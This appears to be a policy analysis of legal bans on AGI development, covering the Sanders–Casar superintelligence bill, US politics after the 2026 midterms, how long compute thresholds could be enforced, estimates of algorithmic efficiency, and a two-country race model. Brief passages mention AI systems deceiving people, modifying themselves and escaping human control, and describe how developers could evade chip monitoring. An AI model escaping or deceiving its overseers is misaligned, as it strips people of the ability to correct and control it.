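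Licensing lets a regulator consider a developer's security and test results as well as the size of a training run. A 2025 Senate bill would set up a federal evaluation programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let a cabinet secretary propose a different definition of those systems later. How much a licensing law delays AGI depends on who runs the agency, so a statute that prevents AGI under one president could allow it under the next.

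Existing copyright law could in theory stop AI training, since developers copy enormous numbers of protected works. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work copied wilfully without permission. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and the case grew to cover roughly 480,000 of them, for a theoretical maximum of about $72 billion. In 2025 Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and went on training models. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission. If higher courts disagreed, developers could pay for licences, use text generated by AI systems, or train in a country with looser rules. Copyright seems more likely to make training expensive than to prevent it, and publishers mainly want payment, so they have little reason to try to stop it.

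Criminal penalties deter individuals most. A company that earns billions can pay a fine and carry on, but an executive sentenced to prison must serve the time personally. Such penalties do little to stop researchers in other countries, and they depend on prosecutors who are willing to bring cases.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill combines several of these methods. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems, and afterwards require any company that builds or sells such systems to hold a federal charter.

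Whether the permanent ban covers AGI depends largely on whether it applies to systems that match people or only to those that exceed them. The early summary by Sanders and Casar included AGI by covering systems that "match" people. The press release they issued with the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only a system that "exceeds" people across most domains. Reports on the introduced bill agree with the press release. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes one that surpasses it in most fields. An AGI that only equalled people would therefore fall outside this part of the definition. The other part covers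 any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people at ordinary work.

The gap between matching and exceeding human performance may be narrower than it looks. An AI that equalled a good specialist in each of a hundred fields would outperform any single person in nearly all of them. It would exceed human performance if the legal standard were one person, but not if it were the best specialist in each field. The sponsors' one-page summaries don't specify which standard applies.

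The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar described this part of the bill as a ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Almost any AGI could deceive people, and one that could do a programmer's job could probably rewrite parts of its own software. If Casar's description is right, the bill would ban AGI after all, and perhaps some existing models. But Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which would leave much more to the regulator's judgement.

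#### When the pause would end

The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard. Chatbots already on sale could probably stay on sale, but read literally, the pause would stop their makers from changing them, even to fix a safety flaw.

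The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Both conditions depend on the executive branch. A president who disliked the pause could end it, perhaps within a year or two, by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules. One who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and senators could help by refusing to confirm the department's secretary. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies, whereas most of an AI department would be new. The pause could therefore be much longer or shorter than intended without another vote on the law.

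After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

#### Penalties and the rest of the world

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting outside any company. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with the assets and intellectual property involved. The ban would cover people who own or fund superintelligence as well as those who build it, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Covering funders may deter more effectively than the prison terms, because a developer that loses its investors can't pay for chips.

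The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also want to use export controls. The American ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to this. When Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed an earlier bill, his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, but both had supported one only if others slowed down too.

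The sponsors argue for the ban mainly on grounds of safety. In their press release, they warn of AI that hacks computers, creates viruses and escapes human control, and they do not mention jobs. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The most prominent American proposal for a development ban therefore has little to do, at least openly, with professions protecting their incomes.

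### After the November elections

Democrats and allied independents won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections. They took at least 228 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with two Senate races undecided on 4 November, according to figures the Indian Express compiled from the Associated Press, Reuters and American networks (*US midterm election results 2026*, 2026). In *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, St. George (2026) calls the result a major challenge to President Trump's agenda.

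The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, said a pause and a superintelligence ban should top the Democrats' agenda from "day 1". Her bill, H.R. 10538, is in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version, S. 5493, is in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ansari sits on two House subcommittees that deal with technology and regulation but leads neither, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

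A Democratic majority would not guarantee enough votes for a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the sponsors but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Oversight seems to have support in both parties, but there is little sign of similar support for a ban.

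Sanders has also proposed that the public own half of America's AI companies and that every American receive a $1,000 dividend. If that became law, a ban would cost both voters and the Treasury money.

President Trump opposes limits on AI development. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that he told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." In the same speech he told officials to call all AI "super intelligence", so he probably wasn't endorsing machines that far exceed people, but he clearly rejected calls to slow down. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes some national security measures. ExecutiveGov says an order he signed in June created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

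The September accord between AI companies and the White House is voluntary too, though it could help a later government by making outside audits normal.

### Who could block an American ban

A federal ban has to get past five veto points. Committee chairs and party leaders can also stop it earlier by never scheduling a vote.

| Veto point | What a ban needs | Position after the elections |
|---|---|---|
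| House | 218 votes if every member votes | Democrats have at least 228 seats, but not all support a ban |
| Senate | 60 votes to end debate | Democrats and allies have at least 54 seats |
| President | A signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto | Trump opposes a ban |
| Courts | A ruling that the law is constitutional | Nobody has tested such a law |
| Enforcing department | Officials who write rules and bring cases | They answer to the president |

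Even if all 54 Democratic senators supported a ban, it would need six Republicans to reach 60 votes. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but Trump could then veto the bill. If everyone voted, an override would take 290 House members and 67 senators. At least 11 of those senators would have to be Republicans, even if Democrats won both undecided races. Unless Trump changes his mind or an AI disaster changes the minds of many Republicans, a federal ban on AI development is unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform human AI researchers about two years before then.

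Congress could get around the Senate's 60-vote rule by taxing large training runs very heavily instead of banning them, because budget bills need only a simple majority. The president would still have to sign the bill, and rich companies might simply pay the tax.

Courts would probably accept that Congress can regulate a national industry. A defendant would have a better chance arguing that the law is too vague, because people must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. A developer can tell whether a training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but would find it much harder to tell in advance whether a system will exceed human cognitive performance in most domains.

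A president can also weaken a law by refusing to enforce it. Congress voted in 2024 to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and Americans kept using the app for a year while the parties arranged a deal. A president who opposed an AI ban could do the same, though executives who broke the ban would risk prosecution under the next president.

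#### Could agencies act without Congress?

The protectionism post suggested stretching existing powers. The nearest precedent in AI is President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. In October 2023 he used it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order never forbade anyone to train a model, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

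Other powers are narrower. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports, which mainly slows developers abroad. The Federal Trade Commission has made some companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, but it must act against one company at a time. Environmental regulators can delay permits for the power plants that supply data centres.

An agency that used such powers to ban all AI training would probably lose in court. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance, and none of these laws clearly permits a ban on AI training. The ban might last a year or two while the lawsuits continued, or only weeks if a judge suspended it.

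### Limits on data centres

Sanders proposed a less direct limit in March 2026. His bill, S. 4214 (U.S. Congress, 2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

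A halt to construction would leave existing data centres running. A training run on 10,000 chips needs only about 14 megawatts, while the largest AI sites use hundreds. An older Senate bill covered data centres with a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that capacity, such a site would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Companies could also put newer chips into existing buildings. The halt would do little to prevent training at today's scale, but it could seriously delay AGI if it needs far more computation than developers now have.

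The halt would be harder to lift than the Sanders–Casar pause because construction could resume only after Congress passed another law. The AI industry would need 60 senators to start building again, the same number its opponents now need to stop it.

Local voters have achieved more than either bill. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 measures on data centres were on ballots in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

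So far the votes have probably moved more data centres than they have prevented. The United States has over 3,000 counties, so even if each of the 33 measures had closed an entire county to data centres, about 99 per cent of counties would remain open. A company rejected by one town may lose months and pay more for land or power lines, but it can usually build elsewhere. National capacity would start to fall if whole states banned data centres, or if the bans covered most of the places with enough spare electricity. Companies might then build abroad, where an American ban on AI development would be harder to enforce.

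Money could also settle many of the complaints. The White House has asked data-centre operators to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" on electricity costs, and Trump has required AI data centres to pay energy dividends to local communities. Tom's Hardware judged these steps too little and too late for most voters. A large enough payment might still satisfy a household that objects to a higher electricity bill, but it would not reassure someone afraid of AGI itself.

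### Laws that bind developers without stopping them

The laws governments have passed on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information. The table compares three of these laws with the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Law | Main compute threshold | What developers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
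| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | 10²⁵ | Test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Sanders–Casar bill, not passed | 10²⁵ | Stop until a department has issued rules, then seek approval | 20 years in prison |

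A developer can obey any of the first three laws and still build AGI. The European law comes closest to a prohibition, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. It would use that power against a particular model and could not stop the company from training it outside Europe.

One reason legislators settle for disclosure laws may be that stricter bills can be vetoed, as happened in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but has no such prohibition.

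Opponents of state regulation have tried to get Congress to override these laws. A proposal in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Its supporters shortened the period to five years and limited the proposal to states that wanted federal broadband grants, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Republicans tried again that November, through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because a president cannot cancel them himself.

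A federal override of state AI laws might not affect the licensing rules that keep AI out of medicine and law. Override proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) predicts that the phrase will remain unclear for years, until courts have ruled on a range of state laws. If courts read it broadly, Congress could cancel California's disclosure rules while leaving medical licensing rules in place.

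In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). It opens with rules for the most advanced AI and a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. A law with sponsors from both parties has a better chance than a ban of reaching 60 votes in the Senate. If the law also overrode state laws, Democrats could demand stricter federal rules in return.

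## How long a ban on development could be enforced

A compute threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders–Casar bill, works only if the authorities can find the training runs that exceed it. They could find most of them today. But developers need less computation every year to reach a given level of ability, so training an AGI might require a huge data centre now, a single room of chips later, and eventually perhaps one computer.

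### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, as Peter Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The few companies that make these chips depend on equally few suppliers of memory and lithography machines. By monitoring these companies, a government could trace each new chip to its buyer. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. A site with 100,000 chips draws roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so it is visible in power records and satellite images.

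Inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Methods for telling the two apart are mostly prototypes, and Barnett thinks they are not yet robust against a government determined to cheat. Countries that distrusted the monitoring could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the use of existing AI.

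Untracked chips are a harder problem. Smugglers already move AI chips across borders, armed forces may keep some at secret sites, and a country that expected a ban could stockpile them. A developer might also divide one training run among many sites, each too small to attract an inspection. Regulators could inspect smaller sites or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but both measures are more intrusive.

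### How long a threshold can hold

Let C₀ be the computation that training an AGI would take with today's methods, C₁ the smallest run the authorities can detect, and g the factor by which the required computation falls each year. After t years, an AGI takes C₀ / gᵗ operations. The threshold fails at time T, when this number has fallen to C₁:

C₀ / gᵀ = C₁, so T = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(g)

Suppose an AGI would take 10²⁷ operations today. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose also that the authorities would overlook 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can complete roughly 10²⁴ useful operations in a year. C₀ and C₁ then differ by a factor of 1,000. If g is 3, the threshold holds for 6.9 / 1.1, or about 6.3 years. It holds for 3.9 years if g is 6, and for 1.7 years if g is 60. g would have to fall to about 1.4 for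 the threshold to hold for 20 years.

Better detection adds little time. If the authorities could find training runs a tenth as large, they would gain about two years with efficiency tripling each year (g = 3) and about seven months with it growing 60-fold (g = 60). To enforce a ban for 20 years at g = 3 through better detection alone, they would have to notice a single chip training for about 15 minutes. A long ban therefore depends mostly on slowing the efficiency gains.

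The ban would delay AGI by somewhat less than T, because AGI would have taken some time to arrive without it. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, and with g at 3, developers would get from 10²⁶ operations to the equivalent of 10²⁷ in about ten months, so the ban would delay AGI by about five and a half years. The delay could be longer, because T is only the time until a hidden AGI becomes possible. Someone would still have to attempt it, using the best methods of the day and risking prison.

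Better chips would shorten the time further if secret developers could buy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If g is 3, the cost of a hidden run would fall by a factor of 3.9 each year, and a developer with a fixed budget could close the thousandfold gap in 5.1 years.

### How fast training is becoming more efficient

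The most widely used estimate of g is 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, based on how fast the price of running freely available models has fallen, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

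Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's ability depends on its training computation, F, and the quality of its methods, b:

ability = k × ln(F) + b

Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to k, which was estimated from only 12 models. Using k from one family of four models gives a yearly factor of 4, while using k from another family gives 20.

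The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that somebody has already achieved. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computation that any model had used to reach each of several levels of ability between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16 each year for the typical level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. A commenter on the full version pointed out that the results for single levels were inconsistent, with yearly factors ranging from about 2 to 30,000. The post's author accepted that the method could not give a precise number and put the likely factor at 20, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

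Catching up is easier than going first because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and they already know that the goal is achievable. If a ban came before anyone had built an AGI, there would be no AGI to copy, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide. Once an AGI existed anywhere, the rates for catching up would apply instead.

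Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations by removing modern features from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most features made little difference. The large exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed 352-fold, a better balance between model size and data reduced it 3.7-fold, and everything else reduced it 2.6-fold. Together these amount to an efficiency gain of about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the figure could be far off. In a separate analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds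 a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and gives an estimate of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times.

| Estimate | Yearly gain, g | Time a thousandfold gap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 14.7 years |
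| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 9.3 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 6.3 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 3 years |
| MIRI, for catching up | 16 to 60 | 2.5 to 1.7 years |

The seven estimates are not fully independent. Hans Gundlach led three of them and Anson Ho of Epoch AI led another three, while MIRI relied on Epoch's figures for training computation. Still, all the central estimates are above 1.4. If progress continued at near its present speed, a threshold would probably fail within ten years.

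### Would a ban slow the research itself?

Researchers made these gains while companies were spending billions of dollars on AI, and a ban would cut much of that spending. To bring g down to 1.4, the ban would have to eliminate about two-thirds of yearly progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, if g is now 3, and 85 per cent if g is now 10.

Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computation, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" progress in algorithms. If the most valuable innovations help only in large training runs, a developer confined to small runs gains little from them. Researchers would also struggle to identify these innovations, since an idea that works well at a large scale can look mediocre at a small one.

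Barnett (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation their inventors had used. Half would still have been possible if the law had limited each inventor to eight H100 chips, or to the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The computation needed for the more resource-intensive innovations doubled every year, so a cap might obstruct more of them in future.

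The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much computing power each one saved. If a few innovations provide most of the savings, a cap that allows half of them could stop most of the progress or very little, depending on which half it blocks. The transformer supports Barnett's finding, since Google's researchers trained the original version in 2017 on eight chips in three and a half days. A ban on large training runs would not have prevented its invention, but it would have delayed the discovery of how well the design worked at a thousand times that scale.

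Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, even though their designs are not very different. It suspects that much of the difference comes from careful selection of text and from text written by other models. Under a ban, firms that prepare such data would lose their biggest customers but could still sell to developers of smaller, permitted models.

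A ban on training might therefore need to cover some research too. Barnett's 2026 analysis concludes that governments would probably have to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would restrict work that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to spread training across many sites. Governments might keep track of the leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the field, so a secret programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and no government could easily prove that it had no secret programme.

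Few governments have tried anything like this with AI. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) attributes that to political and practical difficulties and argues that even the strictest controls on hardware would not be enough to stop progress. In the United States, a rule against publishing research would also invite a First Amendment challenge.

### AI researchers and released models

AI systems that do research could make restrictions on human researchers much less effective. If these systems doubled the pace of progress, so that each year brought two years' worth of gains, a g of 3 would become 9 and the threshold would hold for 3.1 years instead of 6.3. METR's rough finding that development at Anthropic has already doubled in speed makes this a realistic possibility, but Anthropic's researchers and models have enormous computing resources for their experiments, most of which a ban would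 take away.

The gains could become self-accelerating if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. Each improvement would then produce enough additional AI research to bring the next one sooner. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. Epoch AI considers this acceleration less likely than it once did, because much past progress seems to have required ever larger training runs. A ban that stopped those runs would constrain progress further.

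Existing models would also help anyone trying to evade a ban. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's ability while using 3 per cent of the computation. A secret developer could distil released models to reach their level with much less computation, though not necessarily to go beyond it.

A ban would become much harder to enforce if somebody trained an AGI before it took effect or in spite of it. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. The largest freely available models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training normally leaves copies on many machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that all of them have been deleted. The authorities would then have to police the use of small computers, which is why Barnett argues that preventing the training is far easier.

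### What governments could lose for good

*The Closing Window* assumes an international regime that forbids training above a compute threshold and gathers all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Under this regime, governments also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and check one another's compliance. People may keep using existing models, assuming these are neither catastrophically dangerous nor much help in building a dangerous successor. If METR is right about Anthropic, some current models may barely meet those conditions.

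Barnett then lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could make such a regime much harder or impossible, and judges how reversible each would be.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Weaker thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and longer running times | Training spread across many sites; failed limits on research | None |
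| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate and copy itself without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

No such regime exists today, but Barnett rates three of the five political obstacles to one as reversible. A government can change its mind about inspections, but it cannot make researchers forget a method or recover a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Each year without a ban therefore shortens the time a later ban could last. At g = 3, waiting two years shrinks a thousandfold gap to about 110-fold, and a threshold set then would hold for 4.3 years.

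The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he attaches no probabilities or dates to them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He concedes that nobody can say where the points of no return are, and treats this as a reason to prepare early. His proposals include making chips that report their location, selling small customers access to data centres instead of chips, and keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries. These measures would help regulators find hidden training runs but do little about algorithmic progress, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse.

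### Does lasting enforcement need a police state?

If training an AGI eventually takes only a home computer, enforcing a ban would mean watching everybody who owns one. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Nora Belrose warned that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more mildly that holding AI back would generally take lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered developers, and that falling training costs might make this infeasible.

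The formula gives a rough estimate of when this problem would arise. A home computer performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. Suppose developing an AGI initially takes 10²⁷ operations. A year of computing on that machine would then be enough after 11.5 years if g stayed at 3, after 5.5 years if g were 10, and after almost 38 years if the ban reduced g to 1.4.

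*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger's reply to Belrose and Matthew Barnett, argues that ordinary regulation can stall one field while the rest of society carries on. Its main example is American nuclear power. Innovation tends to happen in a few places that are hard to build and maintain, so when regulation crushes one, the work usually doesn't move elsewhere. Countries that flout international rules rarely attract the best researchers. American law also reaches people abroad. Prosecutors tried Sam Bankman-Fried in the United States although he had moved his cryptocurrency business to the Bahamas.

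Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent leave for other industries. That seems likely under a ban broad enough to make AI a poor career. A narrower ban, like the one Peter Barnett describes, would let companies sell access to existing models. They would still profit from making those models cheaper to run, and some of their methods would also make training cheaper. Letting people keep the AI they already use would make a ban more popular, but the revenue would help fund research that undermines the ban.

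The dispute is partly about how long a ban has to last. According to Heninger, Matthew Barnett accepts that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause through steadily tightening regulation, but thinks a 1,000-year pause would take something more drastic. For a ban of a few decades, the objection that enforcement would require a police state is strong only if efficiency keeps improving quickly. Slowing those improvements might take regular interviews with leading researchers and limits on what they may study. These measures would fall far short of a police state, but they would be more intrusive than nuclear regulation, which can rely on inspecting power stations without restricting what physicists study.

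## What happens when one country bans and others do not

A government could not stop a company in another country from building AGI, even if it could find every illegal training run at home. Opponents of a ban often treat this as a decisive objection, and their argument has three parts.

1. A country that bans AGI development hands the lead to its rivals.
2. The lead is worth a great deal, in money and in military strength.
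3. Governments will therefore refuse to ban AGI, or will repeal a ban when they see a rival pulling ahead.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this case after a public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. It warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

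### How much would an American ban slow the world?

If the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

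Catching up with today's best model is not the same as building AGI, so the delay also depends on how fast China would go on from there. Let L be China's lag in years, R the years of work that remain at the American pace, and s China's pace as a fraction of America's. AGI arrives after R years without the ban and after L + R/s years with it, so

delay = L + R/s − R

The table takes L as half a year and assumes that no third country gets there first.

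| Work left at the American pace | Delay if China is as fast | Delay if China is half as fast | Pace at which the delay reaches 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 2.5 years | 9% of America's |
| 5 years | 6 months | 5.5 years | 20% of America's |

China would probably be slower, at least at first. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, and Taiwan makes most new ones. Chinese developers would also lose the American models they now learn from. But American chipmakers would have spare chips to sell, and Beijing might spend more once it saw a chance to lead. It seems plausible that China would move at half the American pace, but not at a tenth of it unless other governments helped to cut off its chips. An American ban alone could therefore delay AGI by years, but probably not by decades.

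### Would developers move abroad?

A ban would leave many of the world's best AI researchers without the work they trained for. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large computing budget to build a leading model. If a few dozen of these people emigrated, the country that took them in could gain a great deal.

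The United States has more of these people to lose. The published credits for three American models, GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, list 2,164 contributors, compared with 544 for three leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Companies differ in whom they credit, so this four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide.

Equipment is harder to move than people. At late-2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion, and the US government can block their export. It could also try to stop researchers from taking their skills abroad, much as Britain once banned exports of textile machinery. But an American can work from home for a foreign company whose chips are in a third country, so a ban would have to cover remote work too.

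After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States offered up to 750 visas to Soviet scientists with weapons expertise. An international centre founded in 1994 kept others in peaceful work at home. If the United States banned AGI, a country that wanted it could offer similar visas to American researchers, and the United States could pay them to stay and work on something else. China already has an AI industry these researchers could join, so Jeffrey Heninger's observation that a crushed field rarely starts up again elsewhere is less reassuring here.

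### What is the lead worth?

Suppose two economies start the same size. One uses AGI and grows by 30 per cent a year, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, while the other bans it and grows by 2 per cent. After five years the first economy is 3.4 times as large as the second, and after ten years it is 11 times as large. A government could hardly keep a ban for decades under those conditions, even if AGI had no military use. If AGI raised growth by only a percentage point or two, the gap would widen slowly enough for a determined government to put up with it.

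Governments also expect military gains. Aguirre says they talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. He thinks they are mistaken because AGI would take power from whoever built it, so a country that won the race and then lost control of its system would gain nothing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also questions whether governments are racing, since only Washington appears to be promoting the idea. It warns that if Washington provokes Beijing into a race, the United States could lose, the rivalry could lead to nuclear war, or the winning system could escape human control. Alibaba's spending plan does not refute the paper's doubt about a race, because a company can pursue superintelligence without its government having decided to race for it. But if Alibaba succeeded,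 Beijing would have the lead even if it had not sought it.

### A two-country game

If governments expect losing control of superintelligence to be bad enough, pausing can be in their own interest. Roussel and colleagues show this with a model in which two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution and may still build superintelligence first. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, which harms both countries equally.

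A safe win is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, so a country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. Let s₁ be the chance that a country keeps control of its system if it wins, and s₂ the same chance for its rival. Each is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

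Suppose two countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. At the lower of Roussel and colleagues' two levels of technological uncertainty, a country that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. If C is 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country if C = 1 | Payoff to the first country if C = 3 |
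|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The first races, the second pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
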